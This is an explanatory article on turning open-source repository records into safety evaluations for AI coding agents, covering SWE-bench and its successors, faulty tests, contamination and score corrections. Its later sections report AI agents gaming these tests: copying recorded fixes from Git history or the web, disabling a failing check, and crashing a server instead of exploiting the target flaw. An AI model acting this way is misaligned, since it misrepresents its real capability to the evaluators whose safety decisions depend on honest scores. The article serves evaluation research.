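# Repository history as a source of safety evaluations for AI agents

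## How repository records become safety tests

A typical open-source project, whose code anyone may read and copy, publishes every change to its files, the bug reports that prompted many of those changes, and notices of security flaws found in it. Evaluators turn these records into tests for AI agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and edit code with little supervision. The evaluators take a problem that human programmers have already solved, hide the solution, and give the problem to the agent.

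A mined task is a test task taken from a change, bug report or vulnerability in a project's real history. A synthetic task is one that someone writes or generates for the evaluation, with no historical original. Mined tasks are realistic and plentiful, take little work to produce, and come with answers that somebody has checked. But many of the problems with these tests arise because nobody kept the records for testing.

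### Three records and their purposes

Programmers store their work in version control systems, of which Git is the most widely used. Git stores work as commits, each of which records a change to a project's files along with its author, date and message. *About Version Control*, a chapter of Git's manual, explains that programmers can use this history to go back to an earlier version, compare changes over time, and find out who introduced a problem and when. Anyone who copies a Git project normally receives its entire history, so every copy is also a backup. This is awkward for anyone testing an AI agent on a project's old bugs, because a complete copy also includes the fixes.

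An issue is a bug report or request filed in a project's issue tracker. *About issues*, a page in the documentation of GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects, describes issues as a way to plan, discuss and track work, including ideas and anything else a team wants to write down. To resolve an issue, a contributor opens a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers (the people who can accept or reject changes) review before merging it into the project. If the contributor writes a keyword such as "fixes" next to the issue's number, GitHub closes the issue automatically. The keyword is important to evaluators because it links a description of a problem to the code that solved it.

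A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, each vulnerability gets one record so that security professionals know they are discussing the same flaw. The MITRE corporation maintains the catalogue, which dates from 1999, with sponsorship from the US government. The CVE Program counts more than 400 partner organisations in 40 countries that may assign entries. The US standards agency, NIST, copies the entries into its National Vulnerability Database and adds details, including a severity score and a CWE, which is a category in the standard list of types of software weakness. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains that staff use only public material and choose from a shortened version of the CWE list. A vendor can contest an entry, which then carries a "disputed" tag.

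These added details have become patchier. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to add them to every entry (NIST, 2026). Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the agency could not clear a backlog dating from early 2024 even though it processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025. It now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to exploit and flaws in critical software or software that the federal government uses. An evaluator who picks vulnerabilities by NIST's CWE labels will therefore probably get a sample that over-represents those groups.

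### From a merged fix to a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) developed a method for building tasks from repository records, and later benchmarks have adapted it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces one of the SWE-bench tasks as a good example. A user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1) because the code referred to a variable before giving it a value. A contributor repaired the function and added a test, and the maintainers merged the pull request.

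The evaluator starts from that merged pull request. It qualifies because it resolves an issue and changes at least one of the project's test files, which suggests the contributor also wrote a test for the fix. The evaluator then restores the code to the commit the contributor started from, where kernS still crashes.

Jimenez and colleagues then assemble the text that the agent will read from the issue's title, its description, and any comments posted before the pull request's first commit. They exclude later comments because those might discuss the solution.

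A script then splits the pull request by file path. Changes to files with "test" in their path become the hidden tests, which the agent does not see. The remaining changes, which are the developers' merged fix, become the gold patch, the task's reference solution.

Before any agent sees the task, the evaluator runs the tests without the gold patch and then with it. At least one test must fail the first time and pass the second. Otherwise the tests can't detect a repair, and the evaluator discards the task. Tests that pass both times are useful for checking that the agent has not broken something else. Jimenez and colleagues also discard a task if the software will not install, or if errors in the first run suggest that the tests call a function by a name that only the gold patch introduced, since no agent could be expected to guess that name.

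Grading repeats the same run with the agent's patch in place of the gold patch. The agent succeeds only if every test that used to fail now passes and every test that used to pass still does. The median SWE-bench task has one test of the repair and 51 tests of existing behaviour. For kernS, the test of the repair checks that the function returns 2x/(x-1) for the expression in the bug report. The agent may repair the function in any way, since the grader doesn't compare its patch with the gold patch line by line. This freedom is the main advantage of grading by tests, but the agent has it only if the tests check behaviour rather than the original contributor's particular choices.

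### Three safety questions

This recipe does not itself involve safety. Evaluators make it a safety test by choosing which question to investigate with the results, and they have used mined tasks to investigate three rather different questions.

Some tests built from repository records measure how dangerous an agent's abilities are. AI companies publish policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. Under its policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI used SWE-bench in 2024 as one of several measures of whether a model had reached the "Medium" risk level for autonomy, which is partly defined by the ability to do software engineering unaided. Other tasks mined from repositories measure attack skills more directly. In CyberGym, the agent must produce a proof of concept for a known vulnerability, meaning an input or program that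 triggers it.

Scores of this kind reflect both the model and its tools. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 solved between 2.7% and 28.3% of a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, depending on the software around it. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the model may only lack the right tools.

An agent's patch can resolve an issue and pass every hidden test but still introduce a vulnerability, because the tests in an ordinary pull request mostly check that a feature works. To test security, evaluators need further tests, and the history of vulnerabilities is an obvious source. They also need a developer baseline, which is the human-written code or human performance they compare the agent against. SusVibes, for instance, gives agents feature requests that human developers had once implemented with vulnerable code.

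Another question is whether the agent behaved acceptably while it worked. An agent may repair the bug, copy the old repair, or tamper with the tests, and a pass mark looks the same in each case. Telling these apart takes a log of the agent's actions and a rule about which actions are acceptable. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark of customer-service work in regulated businesses, illustrates how far results and conduct can diverge. Across 840 runs by seven models, 582 reached the right outcome, but 466 of those failed a separate check on whether the model had followed the required process, which an evaluator looking only at outcomes would have missed. Customer service has far more rules of procedure than bug fixing, so this 80% failure rate should not carry over to code.

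OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that the company's deployment and safety decisions, including those under the Preparedness Framework, depend on measuring capabilities accurately. It warns that flawed evaluations can result in "misrepresenting safety cases", the arguments a developer makes that a system is safe enough to release. OpenAI's audits led it to stop reporting scores on one SWE-bench successor and to withdraw its recommendation of another.

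Which test errors matter most depends on what the evaluation measures. If hidden tests reject correct work, an agent looks less capable than it is, and a company may release it without safeguards that its own policy requires. For code security, the worse error is a test that accepts a vulnerable patch. Contamination makes an agent look more capable, which may seem like the safer error, but it also makes comparisons with earlier models unreliable and can hide that the agent searched for the answer.

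### How the record misleads

Contamination means that the agent had access to the solution. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026), a study of where agents' successes come from, distinguishes exposure before an evaluation from exposure during it, and the two need different remedies.

Training-time contamination occurs when a model saw the task or its solution during training. Training data usually includes public repositories, so the risk is high for any task from a well-known project. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.2 received a task's identifier and a fragment of its description. The task concerned a login function in the web framework Django that queried the database even when it had no username. The model replied with the substance of the gold patch, including the exact condition that the developers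 had added.

Run-time contamination occurs when the agent finds the existing solution while it is being tested. The simplest place to find it is the project's own history. Jimenez and colleagues stored each project as a mirror with its full history, branches and tags. Restoring an old commit changes the visible files but leaves the later commits in the copy, and an agent with a command line can print them unless the evaluator has removed them. The models of 2023 could not do this because they received selected files as text and had no command line. Agents can also find solutions on the web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades such leaks by severity, from search results that only reveal a benchmark's name to pages that contain both the question and its answer. Run-time contamination leaves traces in the agent's log, whereas evaluators can usually only infer what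 a model saw in training by prompting it to recite the material.

Label noise means that some examples are wrongly labelled as correct, incorrect, vulnerable or safe. OpenAI describes a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn in which the issue reports that a function ignores one of its settings. The hidden test passes only if the code issues a deprecation warning in one exact wording. The issue doesn't mention a warning, and the contributors settled on the wording while discussing the pull request, which the agent cannot read. An agent could make the setting work perfectly and still fail. OpenAI says such cases arise because contributors write tests to check one specific change, not to define what any acceptable solution must do. Other tests cover so little of the requested behaviour that an incomplete fix passes.

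Survivorship bias is error from seeing only the cases that passed a filter. Jimenez and colleagues began with 93,139 pull requests from 12 projects. Of these, 11,407 had been merged, were linked to an issue and changed the tests, and 2,294 of those, about 2.5% of the original number, survived the test runs. The survivors are not a random sample. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, argue that requiring a merged pull request with new tests heavily favours small, isolated bugs. In the 500-task subset they examined, annotators judged that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks within an hour. The choice of projects is also a filter. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that selecting popular repositories removes templates and one-off experiments but skews the population. The problem is arguably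 worse in vulnerability catalogues, which hold only flaws that somebody found and disclosed.

### What a faulty test does to a score

The effect of label noise on a score is a matter of simple arithmetic. Let q be the agent's true success rate, a the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and b the share of wrong solutions that they accept. The pass rate that the evaluator observes is then, on average,

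q(1 - a) + (1 - q)b

The first term counts correct solutions that the tests accept, and the second counts wrong ones that they accept. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts with q = 0.9, and the tests have a = 0.2 and b = 0.05. The agent produces 900 correct solutions, of which the tests accept 720, and 100 wrong ones, of which they accept 5. The observed pass rate is 0.725. If a safety policy required stronger safeguards at 80%, this agent would score below the threshold even though 90% of its solutions are correct.

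A perfect agent would score only 0.8 on the same tests, and a true difference of ten percentage points between two agents would appear as 7.5. Weak agents, however, score too high. With q = 0.1, the observed rate is 0.125 because the tests mistakenly accept some of the agent's many wrong solutions. The two errors cancel where q equals b/(a + b), here 0.2. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in evaluations where one language model grades another's answers.

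The formula is much older than AI agents. Epidemiologists know it from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If p is the observed rate, rearranging gives the true one:

q = (p - b) / (1 - a - b)

In the example, (0.725 - 0.05) / 0.75 gives 0.9. The correction fails when a and b add up to 1, because the tests then accept correct and wrong solutions equally often and the score does not depend on q.

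The hard part is estimating a and b, which someone has to do by checking a sample of solutions by hand. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, show how imprecise the correction can be when the sample is small. In their data, 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, largely because the study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV. AI evaluators have an easier task because they can check more cases, but it still takes work. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with b = 0.3 and a = 0.1, estimating the true rate to within an interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 hand-checked answers, however many the automatic grader has marked.

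Real benchmarks have had errors in both directions, some much larger than those in the example. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) corrected a data-engineering benchmark whose grading script and reference answers had penalised correct output, and both of the agents it retested improved substantially. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) reported the opposite error in an agent benchmark, where a defect in the grader had let 1,244 wrong runs pass out of 4,320 runs in total. Correcting the defect cut overall success from 94.3% to 65.5%. No correct run had failed because of it. In the formula, a was zero and b was about 0.83, meaning that the grader had accepted about five out of every six wrong runs. Errors in reference answers can be estimated in the same way. *SALUS* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to its own automatic audit of two benchmarks for writing database queries,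 and estimated that roughly 37% of tasks in one and 27% in the other were faulty.

Applying the same correction to every agent is safe only if the tests' error rates are the same for every agent. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, repairing the grader changed which systems formed the leading group, so the defect had evidently favoured some systems over others. There is a particular reason to expect this on mined tasks. OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to succeed, because they knew details that the tests required but the task description omitted. For such a model, a is lower. Suppose two agents both have a true success rate of 0.9 on the tests described above, and one remembers enough of the original pull requests to satisfy every overly specific test. Its a falls to zero and it scores 0.905, while the other scores 0.725.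 The correction also does not account for survivorship bias, because q is the success rate only on tasks that passed the filters.

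## SWE-bench: coding tasks taken from issue trackers

Jimenez and colleagues tested language models on SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks in 2023, and the best, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. Even when they gave it exactly the files the developers had edited, it solved only 4.8%. The benchmark was hard and realistic, and it soon became one of the most popular tests of programming ability.

OpenAI was using SWE-bench to judge whether models had reached the "Medium" risk level for autonomy when it found tasks that seemed impossible for reasons unrelated to a model's skill. If there were many such tasks, OpenAI would underestimate how close a model was to that level.

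### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was, and again on how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove a task. They flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and removed 68.3% in total. In August 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified, along with all the developers' ratings.

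GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original benchmark had made models look weaker than they were.

The filter probably removed some usable tasks too, as OpenAI acknowledged. If 31.7% of the original tasks were sound and GPT-4o solved a third of them, those tasks account for about 10.5 points of its 16% score. The other 5.5 points would then have to come from solving roughly 8% of the tasks that the developers rejected. This estimate is rough because OpenAI deliberately kept as many of the harder tasks as it could when choosing the final 500.

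### The February 2026 audit

Over the next year and a half, Verified became the standard measure of coding ability in model launches. By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI picked out the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

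The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow because they required one particular implementation. In 26 (18.8%), the tests were too wide because they checked behaviour that was not in the description. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The tests for the task pylint-4551 are too narrow. Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. The user wanted a variable with a text hint to appear in the diagram as "a : String". The contributor who fixed this wrote a helper function called get_annotation, and the test file imports that function by name. If an agent produced the right diagram using a helper with a different name, Python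 would stop with an import error before running any test in the file. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to discard tasks that depended on unguessable names, and OpenAI's reviewers were looking for unfair tests in 2024, but both missed this task.

The tests for the task sympy-18199 are too wide. SymPy's function nthroot_mod finds numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user pointed out that it missed the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, 0 is a fifth root of 17² modulo 17, but the function did not return it. The developers fixed this in a pull request that also resolved two other issues and made the function work when p is not prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues, but the agent sees only the one about the missing root. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

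These faults have different remedies. SymPy's pull request lists all three issues, so an evaluator could repair the task by giving the agent the other two descriptions. The pylint issue contains nothing that would help, so someone would have to tell the agent the name or rewrite the test.

The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. If the engineers were right about them, at least this share of the benchmark is flawed, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests don't reject every attempt, but some may accept wrong answers, and o3 may have passed others because it had seen the required details in training. An agent that failed all 82 flawed tasks and solved the rest would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time.

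Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in June 2025, had put the error rate at only 5–10%. They found 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, examined 40, and judged 14 of them invalid. They then applied that 35% rate to all 85 unsolved tasks, which gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark. Extending it to tasks that only one or two systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

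OpenAI looked at a larger pool of difficult tasks, but this explains little of the gap. Applying Brand and Denain's 35% to OpenAI's 138 tasks gives 48 flawed tasks, still just under 10% of the benchmark. The main difference is that OpenAI's engineers judged a much higher share of the tasks they examined to be flawed. Brand and Denain thought their own standard was very strict, but they were also somewhat reassured that maintainers had approved every fix. Maintainers decide whether a change is good for their project and have no reason to ask whether a stranger could pass its tests after reading only the issue.

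OpenAI's estimate is probably the better one, since it was based on more reviewers per task and a second check, but outsiders can't confirm it. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI published the overall finding without saying which tasks were flawed. This is a step back from 2024, when anyone could download the ratings.

### Wrong patches that pass

OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so its audit was likely to find tests that were too strict and miss tests that were too lenient. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked for tests that were too lenient by starting from patches that had passed. It used GPT-4o to write extra tests for each task, then ran them on both the gold patch and the agent's patch. If the two patches behaved differently, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests had been inadequate.

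One example of a faulty patch passing its test comes from Seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. The task is in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. The issue asks that an existing curve-fitting function handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. In the original test, x and y are missing from the same rows. An agent built by IBM wrote a patch that drops missing values from x and y separately and raises an error if the resulting lists differ in length. The patch passes the original test because both lists shrink by the same amount. If only one x value is missing, the patched function fails with an error, which is roughly what the user had complained about.

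In SWE-bench Verified, Yu and colleagues found 26 tasks with inadequate tests. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed those tests, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. They also found bugs in the program that reads the test results. For instance, it sometimes recorded a line of descriptive text as the name of a test, and so failed to record whether the real test had passed. Once these bugs were fixed too, the number of wrong patches found to have passed rose to 169.

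These errors had only a small effect on scores. The 169 patches came from 45 agents, so the average agent lost fewer than four of 500 tasks, or less than one percentage point. But some scores were close enough that the correction changed the rankings of 11 agents. Amazon's agent had been first with 55% and a competitor, devlo, second with 54.2%, and after the correction they tied at 53.6%.

The true number of wrong patches is almost certainly higher, because the method can only catch mistakes that GPT-4o's tests expose, and only on tasks that at least one agent had already passed. SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so an agent can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass the task. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, cite work by Wang and colleagues in which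 running all of a project's tests lowered measured performance by 4.5%. A maintainer might still reject a patch that passes every test.

### Do models remember the tasks?

During the 2026 audit, OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. It then decided to implement the parameter and wrote that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

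To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had each task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce them. It could change the instructions, reword the question or write the first few words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. Another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much about the task.

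All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini produced details of the issue and the gold patch, including the line numbers. The fix changes the end of a pattern that defines valid usernames, and a good programmer might well have written the same thing, but nobody could have guessed the line numbers.

OpenAI's example from Claude is less convincing. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, and OpenAI presents this as recall of the fix. But those lines were in Astropy before the fix, and the gold patch deletes them. Claude could have learned them from any earlier copy of the library, and an agent attempting the task can open the file and read them. GPT-5's question had also mentioned that the issue was about stopping the behaviour those lines produced. The example is good evidence that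 Claude trained on Astropy's code, but weak evidence that it had seen the solution.

If a model can recite a patch from memory, that text, or something very close to it, was in its training data. The model might have solved the task anyway, so recitation does not show how much its score depends on having seen the patch. A model that cannot recite a patch may still have benefited from seeing it, since remembering that a parameter is called edit_only could be enough to turn a fail into a pass. OpenAI published one example for each model and did not report how many of the 500 tasks each could recite.

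If a model's training data is public, researchers can search it for benchmark tasks. Prathifkumar and colleagues describe a study by Zhou and colleagues that did this for StarCoder, an openly documented coding model, and found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in its data. Researchers can't do this for most leading models, so they have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it has memorised the tasks.

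Prathifkumar and colleagues did this by giving two older Claude models, 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, only the text of an issue and asking which files the fix would change. This should be nearly impossible without seeing the project. For comparison, they used 500 issues from five other popular Python projects in the BeetleBox dataset, along with issues from *SWE-rebench* (2025), a benchmark that continually adds new tasks through an automated pipeline. They then repeated the experiment, this time giving the models a list of the project's files. The results for Claude 3.5 were as follows.

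| What the model had to name | Verified | BeetleBox | SWE-rebench, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every edited file, from the issue alone | 65% | 12% | 17% |
| At least one edited file, from the issue alone | 73% | 43% | 35% |
| Every edited file, with a file list | 76% | 21% | 43% |
| At least one edited file, with a file list | 84% | 69% | 87% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasize the top row, where Claude did more than five times as well on Verified as on BeetleBox. But naming every file is much easier when the fix changes only one, and fixes in Verified tend to be small. In the comparison sets, Claude often found one file and missed others, which suggests their fixes involved more files. Requiring at least one correct file, rather than all of them, removes most of this problem and shrinks the gap to less than a factor of two. With a file list, Claude did slightly better on SWE-rebench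 than on Verified.

Still, 73% against 35–43% is a large difference when the model is given only the issue. Familiarity with the projects, rather than with the particular tasks, may explain some of it. Nearly half of Verified comes from Django, and a model trained on a lot of Django code can locate the relevant code, as an experienced Django programmer could.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring how many points this familiarity adds to an agent's score. They disguised each project before the agent saw it, without changing what the code did. They reworded the issue, renamed files, classes and functions (Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), reordered definitions within files, and rewrote the code around the bug. They ran the project's tests on the reordered and rewritten versions to confirm that the bug was still there and everything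 else still worked. For grading, they translated the agent's patch back into the original names.

On the full Verified set, GPT-5.1 fell from 44.6% to 36.2%, GPT-5.4-mini from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell furthest, by 14.4 percentage points, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the decline. Rewording the issue had no effect on either GPT model and lowered DeepSeek's score by two points, so paraphrasing old tasks is unlikely to help much against contamination.

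The disguise might make the code harder for anyone to understand, since it replaces a helpful name like QuerySet, for a set of database query results, with a misleading one like LedgerSuite. Chen and colleagues checked this by disguising 110 SWE-rebench tasks that dated from after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model scored 17.27% both with and without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise itself didn't make the tasks harder. But that score represents only 19 solved tasks. A drop as large in proportion as the one on Verified would have been four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide, and Chen and colleagues tested only one model.

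Familiarity with the projects seems to have been worth roughly 6 to 11 points on Verified for these models, and memory of specific fixes accounts for an unknown part of that. Jimenez and colleagues had looked for a similar effect in 2023 by comparing tasks from before 2023 with later ones. They found little difference for most models and concluded that models were unlikely to cheat by reproducing later versions of the code. That conclusion was reasonable at the time, but the best model solved fewer than 5% of the tasks, so there were few successes that could have come from memory.

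### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro. Deng, Da and colleagues had built it at the data company Scale AI to address both contamination and unfair tests (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, in three sets. Anyone can download the 731 public tasks. Scale keeps another 858 private to check whether developers are tuning their models to the public ones. The last 276 come from private code that Scale bought from startups.

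The public and held-out tasks come only from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software derived from the code to release it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues reasoned that AI companies would avoid training on such code for legal reasons. This is a guess about how companies behave, since the code is as easy to download as Django's. The choice of licences may have helped somewhat, because when OpenAI ran its questioning procedure on Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model recited a complete gold patch. But by April 2026, according to Ganhotra, OpenAI was attaching a warning about memorization to the Pro score when it launched GPT-5.5, and Anthropic included a similar note about both Pro and Verified when it launched Claude Opus 4.7.

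The tasks are also larger. Deng and colleagues excluded trivial edits, and the average gold patch changes 107 lines across four files. They took tasks from pairs of consecutive commits, so a task did not need a usable issue. Human writers based each description on the available commit messages and discussions. They added a list of requirements based on the tests and, where necessary, the names of the functions and classes that the tests would call. In a task like the pylint one, the agent would therefore be told to write a function called get_annotation.

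GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2% when they were removed. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests rejecting valid solutions, which probably explains much of it. But a detailed list of requirements also tells the agent what to build, and working that out is a large part of a programmer's job. The experiment cannot separate the two effects.

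On the public set, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of this increase comes from changes in how people ran the test. The 23.3% matches the score Deng and colleagues report for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, with a spending limit of $2 per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% with that limit and 41.8% in their main results, which had no such limit. The best model in those main results, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 43.6%. Measured from that score, the rise is 37 points instead of 57, which is still very fast.

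As with the original SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro scores depend on the software around the model. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) found that GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with a plain command line and 54.7% with OpenAI's own coding tool. OpenAI had reported 57.7%. For the smallest version of the model, the choice of tool changed the score by almost 15 percentage points.

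In June 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents because some models had copied the fix from the project's history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that when the firm substituted a different benchmark, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

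In July, OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts. AI agents that could access the code and run tests then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation five months after making it.

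Many of the faults were the same as in Verified, even though Deng and colleagues had designed the requirements to prevent them. The Decoder gives an example from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. Human writers had added a second description of the task, which could also conflict with the tests.

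### Why 30% broken does not mean a 70% ceiling

Even if 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent could legitimately score more than 70%, because "broken" covers tests that accept incorrect solutions as well as tests that reject correct ones. The best score was already 80.3% when OpenAI published the audit. The audit's engineers chose tests that check too little as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, and its AI agents did so for 4.1%, or about 30.

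Without those tasks, about 180 remain that the engineers considered broken in ways that could penalize good work. If all of these were impossible and an agent passed everything else, it would score 75.4%, or 76.7% using the AI agents' lower counts. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks, 36 more than the first limit allows and 26 more than the second.

So the model with the top score must have passed some tasks whose tests or instructions were unfair. It could have done so legitimately, since a strict test still accepts some correct solutions, and an agent that follows the conventions of the surrounding code may happen to choose the right name. It could also have known about the second space because it remembered the original fix or found it during the test. Or the reviewers may have been too quick to call some tasks broken. The score alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

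The score still gives a range for the model's success rate on the sound tasks. Suppose the engineers were right about all 249 broken tasks and the other 482 were fine. If the model passed every broken task, it solved 338 of the sound ones, or 70%. If it solved all 482 sound tasks, it passed 105 of the broken ones. Its success rate on sound tasks could therefore be anywhere from 70% to 100%. A company whose safety policy required stronger safeguards at 90% could not tell from this score whether the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI could replace the range with a single number by rescoring the model on the tasks its reviewers considered sound, and if it published the list, anyone else could too.

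## Agents that look up the recorded fix

An evaluator who builds a task from a merged pull request can restore the project's files to their state before the fix, but the fix remains on GitHub and in later releases of the software, available from package registries. Public websites also host copies of benchmarks, sometimes with the gold patches and hidden tests. An agent with web access can find any of these. Sometimes the fix is already on the machine the agent is using, so the agent can find it without web access.

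### Later commits left in the test environment

Removing a project's later commits from a Git repository takes more than moving or deleting a branch, because a branch is only a named pointer to a commit. As Gui explains in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), the later commits stay in Git's storage until a cleanup command removes them. By default, the cleanup keeps recent commits and any that appear in Git's log of where each pointer used to be.

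In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents were searching projects' histories for later commits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for NIST, then looked for similar cases in its own logs. CAISI had given five models 498 of the benchmark's tasks, with internet access so that they could install software. OpenAI's o3 had solved two tasks after finding a newer version of the code. Its methods included downloading the code from GitHub and installing the latest release of a library to read its source. Claude Opus 4 had opened some later commits, but never the one that fixed the issue it was working on.

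CAISI also found other kinds of cheating. On Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, GPT-5 solved puzzles with answers it found online in three cases, and o3 did so in one. On CVE-Bench, where an agent must attack a server through a particular known vulnerability, GPT-4o passed a task by flooding the server with random data until it stopped responding, instead of using the vulnerability. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five tasks with patches that would not have worked as real fixes, including one that disabled the failing check. CAISI concluded that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, but attempts were much more common.

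SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later commits from their test environments, but related benchmarks still had them. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes the problem in SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages, none of them Python. The code that prepared the test environments removed later commits only from Python projects. Task descriptions could also include the number of the original pull request, which agents could use to find the fix. After a proper cleanup, none of the eight models tested scored higher than before. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points and Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0.

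SWE-bench Pro had the same fault. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, estimated that the fault raised the scores of affected models by up to 6.9%. They also tried to reproduce 66 scores that AI companies had published for their own models on four benchmarks. They matched or beat 61, and four of the other five were on SWE-bench Pro. This suggests that the leak raised some published scores, although five cases is a small number.

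Models differ a lot in how often they exploit such a leak. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* reports an analysis by Datacurve, a startup with a competing benchmark. Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had read the recorded fix in more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed. These runs made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never read the fix.

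### Cursor's audit of 731 runs

Cursor, which sells an AI code editor and its own coding model, studied whether agents look up fixes on the web as well as in the project's history (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, 2026). An AI agent read the logs of 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, with the model set to maximum effort. The auditing agent saw the task description and everything the model did, but not whether the run passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

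In 57% of all runs, the model found the merged pull request or the repaired file online and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's history. The SWE-bench maintainers' cleanup would have prevented only the lookups in the project's history, and Cursor was using copies of the environments that predated the cleanup.

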